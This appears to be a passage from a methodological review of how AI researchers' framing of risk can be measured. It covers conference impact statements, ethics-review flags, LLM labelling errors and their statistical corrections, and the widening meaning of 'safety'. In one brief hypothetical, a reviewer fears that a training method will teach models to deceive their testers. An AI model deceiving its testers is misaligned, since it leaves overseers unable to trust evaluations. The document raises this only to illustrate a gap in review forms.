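NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. On the checklist, authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, and they could answer "no". Any such discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

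*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. A manual check of 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match found no missed discussions, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. That rate would raise the true share to 48%, still only about half of the previous year's 90%.

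Someone who searched the full texts of NeurIPS papers for discussion of societal impact without knowing about the rule would see a jump in 2020 and a collapse in 2021, as if researchers had become alarmed and then calmed down. Corpora of abstracts, like Silva's, avoid this problem because the rule didn't apply to abstracts. The 33% is probably the better measure of what researchers write by choice, though the checklist still encouraged them to discuss impact.

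Liu and colleagues then coded 231 of the 2021 statements. Authors often placed the cause of harm outside their own work, with 14% of statements pointing to malicious users and 18% to uses outside the intended setting. Although the organisers had asked about negative impacts, 36% also discussed positive ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and the authors had implemented one in just five papers (2.2%). Authors who assigned responsibility for reducing harm often left this work to practitioners, their subfield or future research. In Entman's terms, many of these statements include a problem and a cause but no remedy.

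These figures can't be compared with the 2020 ones to show a trend, because the two studies used different codebooks and the authors in 2021 were largely volunteers.

### Ethics flags in peer reviews

ICLR publishes the reviews of every submission, including rejected ones, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so ICLR is the obvious source for large studies. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews. Referees had ticked a box on the review form to request an ethics review for 2,498 submissions, 107 of them in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. ICLR grew several times over in those years, so the share of flagged papers must have risen much less than tenfold.

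Whether a paper is flagged for ethics review may depend heavily on who reviews it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees to test its own consistency, and Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) compared the flags in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 95.58% of the papers, but chance alone would give 95.03%, so kappa is only 0.11, far below the values in the earlier comparisons of human coders.

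Ethics specialists often found nothing wrong with the papers that reviewers had flagged. Of the papers that two specialists read, about 35% raised no ethical issue for either, according to figures from Bengio and colleagues. Some reviewers had flagged papers only for presenting results badly. A keyword search that the organisers ran late in the process also found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that no reviewer had flagged. Papers have been wrongly flagged at other venues too. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) count about 247 papers referred for ethics review, 50 of them in error.

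A yearly rate could still be informative if reviewers made the same mistakes every year. The NeurIPS form changed too often for that.

| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged | Rate | Naming the ethical issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | Optional |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419, depending on the account | 3.5% or 4.0% | Optional, with "I don't know" among the choices |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | Compulsory |

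The flag rate presumably fell in part because the form began requiring reviewers to name an issue, which stopped some of them from flagging papers without a reason. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 115 of the 419 flags in 2022 came without any stated issue, and that 103 of those papers had no apparent problem. NeurIPS (2023), in its own account of that year's process, interprets the fall as a sign that researchers take ethics more seriously.

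The same change probably inflated the figures for particular concerns. Flags for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 to 122 between 2022 and 2023, but four of the seven areas on the form at least doubled that year, including legal compliance and inadequate evaluation of data. The rise in fairness flags therefore may not reflect a surge of interest in fairness.

A more basic problem is that flag counts could miss a rise in worry about frontier safety. The NeurIPS form reproduced in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) has options for discrimination, privacy, copyright, plagiarism, consent and harmful applications, among others, but none for misalignment or loss of control. A reviewer who thinks a training method will teach models to deceive their testers would have to tick "inappropriate potential applications" or leave it unticked.

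Reviewers' written explanations are more promising than the boxes they tick. The ICML 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), asks reviewers who flag a paper to explain their concerns in detail. A language model could code those explanations for the problem, cause and remedy they describe, as it would an abstract.

### What authors do when a reviewer objects

Reviews also show how authors and reviewers negotiate a paper's framing, which a corpus of finished papers can't show. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private. Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the public reviews and removing something in 6. Much of what they wanted added was discussion, for example of possible misuse. When authors replied, they always agreed to at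 least some of the changes.

Nishi and colleagues tracked such promises after the review ended. Of the submissions they flagged, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and they traced 446 of these to a later public version. They then compared the passages and methods the reviewer had objected to in the two versions.

| What changed in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
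| Mainly the wording: limitations, claims, discussion of harm | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

The research did not change in 83% of cases. Nishi and colleagues found, in the complete review histories of 25 papers, that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped some of those concessions after the paper was rejected. Only 3 of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, and one of them described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

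The figures may understate the effect of a flag, because authors who gave up a project after an objection left no second version. They also can't show that the flag caused the rewording. The 153 papers still matter for tracking frames, because a third of the authors described the harm differently while doing the same research. A shift in how published papers present risk may therefore partly reflect what reviewers have started to demand.

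Flags are a small part of what referees write. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) sorts the individual criticisms in ICLR reviews by type. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in the reviews for the 2027 conference, while requests for more or broader experiments rose from 13% to 18% and requests for statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. Some of this change may come from reviewers who write with the help of language models. The same method would suit a study of risk, with categories such as "ignores misuse" or "overstates the danger". Such a study should collect reviews while the process is running, because some of the record disappears. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) preserves the changes in reviewers' scores for 2024 and 2025, which are no longer available through the usual channels.

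### How to analyse talks

Studies of how AI researchers frame risk have relied mostly on written texts, although recordings of talks are plentiful. NeurIPS (2021), for instance, had authors prepare videos about their accepted papers through the company SlidesLive. Those short videos mostly restate the papers. Invited talks are more interesting, because speakers can discuss the whole field and say what they think researchers should worry about.

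One difficulty with talks is that organisers choose the speakers. Inviting three safety researchers one year and none the next would change how the talks frame risk, even if no researcher's views had changed. The list of speakers is still worth recording as a measure of whom the organisers want people to hear, but in a separate column from what the speakers said.

There are also very few invited talks. Suppose a study collects 20 a year, and speakers discuss catastrophic risk in 5 of them one year and 10 the next. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 47% for the first year and 30% to 70% for the second, so the doubling could still be due to chance. Pooling three or four years of talks would narrow the intervals but make it harder to tell when any change happened.

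Recorded talks also have to be transcribed. Transcription software tends to get technical terms and names wrong, and a keyword search will miss those mistranscribed terms. Errors in small words may do more damage. If the software turns "we can't control these systems" into "we can control these systems", it reverses the speaker's stance, and later steps won't detect the error. Error rates also vary with accent and sound quality, so some terms may seem to become more common only because the software transcribed newer recordings more accurately. A careful team would correct a random sample of transcripts from every year by hand.

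The labelling could follow Silva's approach, with passages of a few minutes in place of abstracts and a score for how central the risk is to the talk. Audience questions and the answers to them deserve their own label, since the answers are less rehearsed than the talk. The most informative comparison would be between a talk and the same speaker's papers from the same year. If speakers regularly raise dangers on stage that they leave out of their abstracts, the difference would give a rough idea of how much the abstracts omit. Following the same people over several years would avoid the problem of changing speakers, but it would shrink the sample further.

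### Close reading of company safety documents

Some texts about AI risk, such as those on company websites, go through more people before publication than any paper does. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", took the first 25 results and removed irrelevant pages. They used critical discourse analysis to examine how language gives some people authority and leaves others out. Two of them built a codebook by separately coding small batches of documents and comparing notes, and one then coded the whole set.

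They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely said who would answer for harm that had already happened. In one document, Google promises to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without naming anyone who would face consequences. The companies asked for regulation but wanted it narrow, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word. They also stressed that nobody can foresee every problem in a laboratory. De and her co-authors point out that this argument both justifies releasing systems gradually and excuses failures in advance.

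A keyword list would get the Google passage backwards and count it as a mention of accountability. It could also misread comparisons. Anthropic likens the testing of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations, and a list that treats "nuclear" as a sign of catastrophe would flag this passage even though it makes the danger sound manageable. A language model with a codebook would probably handle both passages if the codebook asked who bears the consequences when something goes wrong, but people had to read closely to come up with that question. A model that labels one document at a time would also miss the double use of uncertainty when one document uses it to argue for gradual release and another uses it to excuse failure.

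Close reading also has weaknesses. De and colleagues started with a broad idea of safety that includes inclusion, transparency and accountability, and they were already critical of corporate power. Another reader could object that companies settle liability in contracts and courts, so its absence from blog posts means little. The sample also depended partly on Google's search ranking, and the documents, which they finished collecting in July 2025, do not show how the companies' framing changed over time. To measure change, a team could turn the question about accountability into a codebook entry and apply it to dated documents, using archived copies of pages that the companies have since rewritten.

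## How often do automated labels go wrong, and can the errors create a false trend?

Most of the trends described so far depend on labels assigned by a language model, and every labeller gets some papers wrong, even when everyone agrees on the definition of safety. If the error rate is the same every year, the measured trend will have the right direction, but its size can be badly wrong. A changing error rate can create a trend where none exists.

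### What steady errors do to a trend

Suppose that a share p of one year's papers are truly about frontier safety. The model finds a fraction r of them (its recall), which adds rp to the share it reports. All the other papers make up 1 − p of the total. The model wrongly labels a fraction f of those (its false-positive rate), which adds f(1 − p). The observed share q is the sum:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

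Solving for p gives the corrected share:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose a model finds 90% of safety papers and wrongly labels 1% of other papers as safety papers. If the true share of safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, as in Silva's count, the measured share would rise from 1.4% (0.9 × 0.5% + 1% × 99.5%) to 6.7%, making a 13-fold increase look less than fivefold.

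Labeling errors distort the rise in percentage points much less than the growth multiple. If recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f) are constant, the observed change is the true change multiplied by r − f, so the true rise of 5.9 points appears as 5.3. The growth multiple is distorted more because false positives inflate the small early share by a much larger proportion than the large late share.

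Silva's data show this effect. Before the second model removed papers for which safety was only a side note, safety's share of papers was roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. It rose from near 2% in 2020 to near 8% in 2025, a fourfold increase instead of a 13-fold one. Silva points out that the two series rise in parallel, which is good evidence that safety's share grew by about six percentage points. But the 13-fold figure depends on whether the second model was right to remove about three quarters of the 2020 candidates.

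Steady error rates can also create a false trend in how safety papers are worded. In the example, only 31% of the papers labelled "safety" in the early year are correctly labelled, compared with 86% in the late year, because real safety papers were much rarer in the early year. Suppose that in both years 11% of real safety papers and 5% of wrongly labelled ones mention harm to people. The measured share of safety papers that mention harm would rise from 6.9% to 10.2% without any change in how authors write.

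### How changing errors create a trend

If the true share stays at 2% and recall at 90%, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the observed share rises from 2.3% to 3.8%. A reader would conclude that attention to safety had grown by almost two thirds, although only the model's false-positive rate had changed.

The overall false-positive rate can rise even if the model's error rate on each kind of paper stays the same. A labeller is more likely to mistake an ordinary paper about chatbots for safety research than to make the same mistake with a paper about medical scans. Suppose it wrongly labels 3% of non-safety papers on language models and 0.1% of all other non-safety papers. If papers on language models grow from 10% to 50% of the non-safety papers, the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to about 1.6%. The field has gone through roughly this kind of shift, so it is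 unsafe to assume a constant error rate.

The labeller can also change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may alter the models they offer online without telling users. Someone who labels each year's papers as they appear could therefore use a different model each year under the same name. Relabelling all years in one run, with a model whose weights are public, is safer. Silva used such models for all six years.

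False positives are unlikely to explain the whole rise in Silva's trend. The model labelled only 0.49% of 2020 papers as safety, so even if every one of those labels was wrong, its false-positive rate that year was at most about half a percent. To produce the whole rise, that rate would have had to reach about 6% by 2025, which is hard to believe of a model applying a detailed codebook.

The smaller changes are less certain. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers labeled as safety rose from 4.0% to 6.4%. If recall was 90% and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3%, the true share would have risen only from 3.4% to 3.9%. Nearly half of the 1,282 papers labeled as safety in 2025 would then be mislabeled. This seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires a human check.

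### What Silva's checks could find

When Silva had another developer's model, Gemma 4, repeat the labelling, the weakest label was whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, with a kappa of only 0.46 despite 85% agreement. Kappa is low partly because most papers were labelled yes, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If both models had labelled 77% of the papers yes, chance agreement would have been 0.77² + 0.23² = 65%, and kappa would have been 0.58. The published kappa implies chance agreement of about 72%, which fits only if Gemma 4 labelled roughly 91% yes. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore have been papers that the original model removed and Gemma 4 would have kept, so the low kappa also reflects a real difference in strictness.

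The author who reviewed the 131 disagreements sided with the original model much more often on some labels than on others.

| Label in dispute | Disagreements | Author sided with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Safety or ethics is central to the paper | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Three labels about race | 35 | 30 (86%) |
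| All | 131 | 96 (73%) |

The 85% in the second row is reassuring, because it suggests that the stricter model was usually right to remove papers. The 73% covers only the hardest cases, where at least one model had to be wrong, so the accuracy of Silva's labels over the whole corpus is surely higher.

The review could not catch errors that both models share, and high agreement doesn't mean such errors are rare. In an invented example, two models each mislabel 10 of 100 abstracts. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 abstract, and they will disagree on about 18. If they often mislabel the same abstracts, both might be wrong on 5, and they would disagree on only 10. Agreement is higher in the second case, at 90% instead of 82%, even though the models share five times as many errors.

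Both models are likely to make the same errors because they read the same abstracts with the same prompt. For example, if the prompt's rule for interpretability is too broad, both will follow it.

Missed papers are the hardest errors to find. The check included 200 papers that the first stage had dropped, and among the disagreements the author found none that should have been kept. When a random sample of n papers contains no errors, the true error rate can still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 papers. The first stage dropped 60,916 papers, so as many as 900 safety or ethics papers could be missing. If all 900 were about safety, Silva's total of 2,182 would be about 30% too low. To find such errors, people would need to label a random sample of papers, including ones on which the models agree, without seeing the models' labels.

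### Correcting the share with hand-labelled papers

The formula for p is the simplest correction, but it requires good estimates of r and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when r − f is small. If a model finds 50% of safety papers and wrongly labels 30% of the others as safety papers, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed share becomes a five-point error in the corrected share.

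Rare subjects are hard to measure even with a good model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Any observed share below 3.2% would have given a negative corrected share, so the researchers set negative results to zero.

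With an error rate of 3 out of 94, every safety share in Silva's count before 2024 would become zero. The rate is also very uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 9.0%.

Newer methods skip the separate estimates of r and f. They use a random sample of reference labels to measure the model's net error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed the following estimate of a share:

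corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for "safety" and 0 for anything else. A false positive therefore adds 1 to the sum of differences, a missed paper subtracts 1, and correct labels add nothing. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. In the example of the false trend, suppose each year has 10,000 papers and people label a random 1,000 of them.

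| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Model's share | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| False positives in the sample | 5 | 20 |
| Missed papers in the sample | 2 | 2 |
| Net error | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Corrected share | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The false trend disappears, but only because each year has its own sample. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used this method to correct the shares of several kinds of tweet, with a separate correction for each political camp, but assumed that the classifier's errors stayed constant over time. A study of trends needs to check that assumption.

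The corrected share also has a margin of error. The 95% interval is

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled papers and N the number in the corpus. When the corpus contains every accepted paper and the aim is only to describe those papers, the second term can be left out. In the late year the margin is then about 0.9 points either way, which is no better than the 1,000 hand labels would give on their own. The model's labels add nothing because it makes about as many errors as there are safety papers to find.

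*PPI++* (2023) refines the method to deal with this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for the late year is about 0.5, which cuts the margin to roughly 0.7 points.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning. It gives every paper a corrected label:

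corrected label = g + (R / π) × (human label − g)

Here g is a prediction of the right label, in the simplest case the model's own label. R is 1 if a person has read the paper and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose the paper for reading. The average of the corrected labels is an unbiased estimate of the true share even if g is poor, as long as the researcher knows π and every paper had some chance of selection.

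π can vary between papers, so people can read more of the papers that matter most. In the late year, the model labels 376 papers as safety, 196 of them wrongly. A team with time to read 1,000 papers could read all 376 (π = 1) and a random 624 of the other 9,624 (π ≈ 0.065). Each false positive then gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) = 0. If the team finds a missed safety paper among the 624, its corrected label is 0 + 1/0.065, or about 15, because it also represents similar papers that nobody read.

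On average, the team would find one or two missed papers. If it found none, the estimate would be 1.8%, and if it found three, the estimate would be 2.3%. The margin falls from 0.9 points to about 0.3 with the same amount of reading.

Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on 18 collections of texts with known labels. In the one on misinformation, a language model labeled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but its estimate of the share of texts with a given label was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. After correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 with the human labels alone, so the model's labels helped only a little.

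Researchers have rarely used such corrections. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 90% reported simple statistics such as proportions, but only one study corrected for misclassification.

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, but some abstracts are so ambiguous that careful readers will never agree on them. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, with every ambiguous text counted as a no at the lower end and as a yes at the upper end. Suppose that a model labels 640 of 10,000 papers as safety, and that 150 of those and 200 of the other papers are ambiguous. The share of safety papers then lies between 4.9% and 8.4%. To avoid having people read every paper to find the ambiguous ones, they suggest using disagreement between several models as a guide and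 correcting it with a small human-read sample.

A range that wide would be larger than most yearly changes. For a trend, however, deciding ambiguous cases the same way every year matters more than which way the readers decide them. Giving readers abstracts from all years in random order, with the dates removed, would help keep their decisions consistent.

### How the choice of model and prompt can change the result

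Even a careful researcher has to choose a model and write a prompt, and other reasonable choices might have given a different result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and several prompts for each task, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Most hypotheses compared two groups of texts. One example is that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

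The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Models missed real differences more often than they invented false ones. The error rate ranged by task from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and on frames. The high error rates on frames are a concern for studies of how researchers frame risk.

Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily someone could deliberately get a chosen result. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, someone could invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

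These figures probably overstate the danger to a trend as large as Silva's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better. The "wrong" conclusions also include cases where human and model labels show nearly the same difference but only one is statistically significant. Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, reaching about 70%. A rise from 34 of 6,946 papers to 1,282 of 20,160 is far from that threshold. A change from 10.6% to 11.3% in how often safety papers mention harm to people is much more vulnerable to labeling errors, as is any shift of a few points in frames.

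Newer studies have found similar problems. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used eight language models to rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in American schools. The programme appeared to help whichever model did the scoring, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 in the original study, which used human raters. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. The paper also repeated a study of how Russian state television credits officials for economic news. Some models reproduced the original finding that officials get the credit for good news, but results from others suggested that officials get the blame for bad news.

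Yang and Wang used a simulation to show why accuracy is a poor guide. They set the true effect of a drug on reported side effects at 1.0 and gave the records to three artificial coders.

| Coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

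The least accurate coder produced the result closest to the truth, and the two accurate coders erred in opposite directions. The size of the bias depended on whether the errors differed between the groups being compared. In a study of trends, the groups are years, so a model that is 94% accurate overall can still create a false trend if it labels the language of 2020 more accurately than that of 2025.

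The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways that kept its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only about 3 points, but rearranging the clauses gave results that differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. Silva gave both models the same prompt, so their agreement doesn't show how the shares would change under a different wording. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. For a tracker, that would mean publishing several trend lines instead of one.

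They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings fell to about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to 30% or more. Correction methods such as Egami's brought it back to about the intended 5%, but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone worked better than every method that used a model.

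That result need not contradict the case for prediction-powered inference, because the benefit of a model depends on how many errors it makes compared with how much human labels vary by chance. For frontier safety, a good model can save a lot of reading.

### How many reference labels a tracker needs each year

Suppose that safety's share rises by one percentage point in a year, from 6.4% to 7.4%, and that the tracker wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of hand-labelled papers needed in each of the two years is

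n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

where d is the rise (0.01), 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The v terms give the variance of a single observation in each year.

With human labels alone, v is p(1 − p), which is 0.0599 in the early year and 0.0685 in the late one. So n = 7.84 × 0.1284 / 0.0001, or about 10,100 papers a year.

With prediction-powered inference, v is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the human one, which is very close to the share of papers the model mislabels. For a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, that share is 0.1 × 0.064 + 0.01 × 0.936 = 0.0158 in the early year and 0.0167 in the late one. So n is 7.84 × 0.0325 / 0.0001, or about 2,500 papers a year.

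| Method | Hand-labelled papers per year |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10,100 |
| Random sample, model with 90% recall and 2% false positives | 4,000 |
| Random sample, model with 90% recall and 1% false positives | 2,500 |
| The same model, with extra reading of the papers it labels as safety | 1,700 |
| Random sample, model with 95% recall and 0.3% false positives | 1,000 |

In a corpus of 20,000 papers a year, the numbers are somewhat lower because the sample is a large part of the corpus. The figure for human labels alone falls to about 6,700, and the others fall by less than a fifth.

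At two minutes an abstract, one person would need about 83 hours to read 2,500. Measuring agreement requires a second reader, which would double the total. A funded project could do this, but it is far more work than anyone is likely to do for a blog post or a single conference paper. Silva's human review covered 124 papers over six years, or about 20 a year.

Detecting a longer trend takes much less labelling. If the share rises by one point every year for five years, fitting a line through all five years requires about 130 hand-labelled papers a year with the 1% model. That figure is optimistic, since each year's sample would contain only about two errors for estimating the correction. For a rise as large as the one from 0.5% to 6.4%, the formula gives about 150 hand-labelled papers from each of the two years, with no model. Two people could read those 300 abstracts in a couple of days.

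## Can the words change while researchers' views stay the same?

Even if every label is right, a trend in the labels shows only what researchers write, which can change for reasons that have little to do with their views on risk. A word can take on a wider meaning. Authors can give familiar work a more fashionable name or use language models to rephrase their abstracts. New people can join the field, and a preprint server can change what it accepts. Most of these changes happened between 2019 and 2026, but it is hard to work out how much each contributed.

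### A wider meaning for "safety"

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" now covers far more than it used to. The paper borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in two ways. In the 1970s "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. People later applied it to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder acts, including ones that happen once or without intent.

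Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering meaning of "safety", in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, the word has come to cover more kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted discrimination and effects on democracy among the things it should test for. The word has also come to cover milder harms, extending from injury and trauma to low mood and dependence on a chatbot, and some researchers want safety benchmarks to include users' mental health. Fearnley and Habli attribute this mainly to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a reactor's control system, can make a lonely user dependent on it.

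Fearnley and Habli compare quotations, most of them from 2023 or later, with a definition from safety engineering. The comparison shows that people in AI use the word "safety" more broadly than safety engineers do. It is weaker evidence that AI researchers have changed their own usage, and Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. Existential risk was placed under AI ethics in Juric's 2020 searches and under safety in Silva's codebook, which is a better sign of change within the field.

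The meaning of "AI safety" may also have narrowed in some places. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote their review because they thought public debate had narrowed AI safety to existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that many safety researchers would accept a broad definition if shown one, but use a narrower one when deciding what belongs in their field. The accounts of widening and narrowing could both be right if governments were broadening the term while parts of the research community narrowed it. A tracker built on policy documents and one built on laboratory websites would then show opposite trends.

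Keyword counts are most distorted when a word's meaning widens. Suppose conferences accept 10,000 papers a year, 400 of them about fairness, and the share of fairness papers that use the word "safety" rises from 5% in 2019 to 40% in 2025. The number of fairness papers that mention safety would rise from 20 to 160, or from 0.2% to 1.6% of all papers, without any researcher changing subject or opinion.

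To distinguish a change in wording from a change in research, readers would take a random sample of papers from every year and record whether each one fits a fixed written definition of safety research and whether it contains the word "safety". If the word becomes more common in papers that don't fit the definition, its meaning has widened, and if a larger share of papers fits the definition, the research itself has changed. Studies that label papers with a codebook, as Silva's does, already have the labels and could check for the word with a simple text search.

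### Old work under a new name

A word's meaning changes across a whole community, whereas relabelling is one team's choice about one paper, usually made because the new name brings some advantage. In the invented scan example, the team could truthfully write that fewer registration errors make surgery safer, and submit the same network as "safe medical AI".

In 2024 Ren and colleagues described three ways capability research can pass as safety research. Readers may treat a paper as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Companies may advertise safety scores that rise whenever a model gets better overall, especially when regulators are watching. And researchers may describe ordinary work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. Psychologists call the underlying mistake the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names.

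Ren and colleagues measured how easy these routes would be to take, not how many papers took them, by checking which safety scores rise with general capability. The results varied a great deal even within one subject, such as calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across the chat models they tested, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. A team that trained a bigger model could therefore report a large improvement in "calibration" with the first measure and little or none with the second.

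On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, however, more capable models did slightly worse, with correlations between −28% and −43%. This probably limits how much of the growth in Silva's count is relabelled capability research. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards make up 31% of the safety papers there, and it is hard to pass off a more capable model as progress on these. Alignment training, where the standard scores do follow capability, makes up 18%, and if relabelling is common, much of it is probably there. It is unclear whether interpretability, the largest subfield, is open to relabelling, because it had no established benchmarks for Ren and colleagues to test.

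Later research makes the check look less dependable than it did in 2024. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20 models. A different score for the same answers, which gives equal credit for harmless and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71. So whether a test seems to mainly measure capability can depend on the score and on which models are in the sample. R-Judge's headline score also has a flaw unrelated to capability, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which is higher than five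 of the 21 models with valid results.

Benchmarks aren't enough to determine how often authors relabel their work. That would require readers to judge whether each paper is safety research from its methods and results, without seeing the title, abstract or introduction. Their judgments would sometimes differ from the abstracts even without relabelling, since the same experiment can be safety research or not depending on its purpose. But if the mismatch has grown since 2020, relabelling is the most likely reason.

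### New people with different habits

A change in who is publishing, known as a composition effect, can produce a whole trend by itself. Suppose veterans in a field write about risk in 2% of their papers and newcomers in 8%, and everyone writes the same number of papers. As newcomers become a larger share of the field, the share of papers about risk rises, even if no researcher's views change.

| | Share of authors, early year | Share of authors, late year | Share of their papers about risk, both years |
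|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| Newcomers | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Whole field | 100% | 100% | 3.2%, rising to 5.6% |

The early total is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%, and the late one is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.6%. Attention to risk has grown by three quarters although no group writes about it more often. A simple formula splits any such change into two parts:

change in total = Σ (average weight × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in weight)

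The weight is a group's share of authors, and the rate is how often its members write about risk. The averages are over the two years, and Σ means adding up the groups. The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the composition effect. In this example the first sum is zero, so the whole rise comes from the second, which is 2% × (−0.4) + 8% × 0.4 = 2.4 points.

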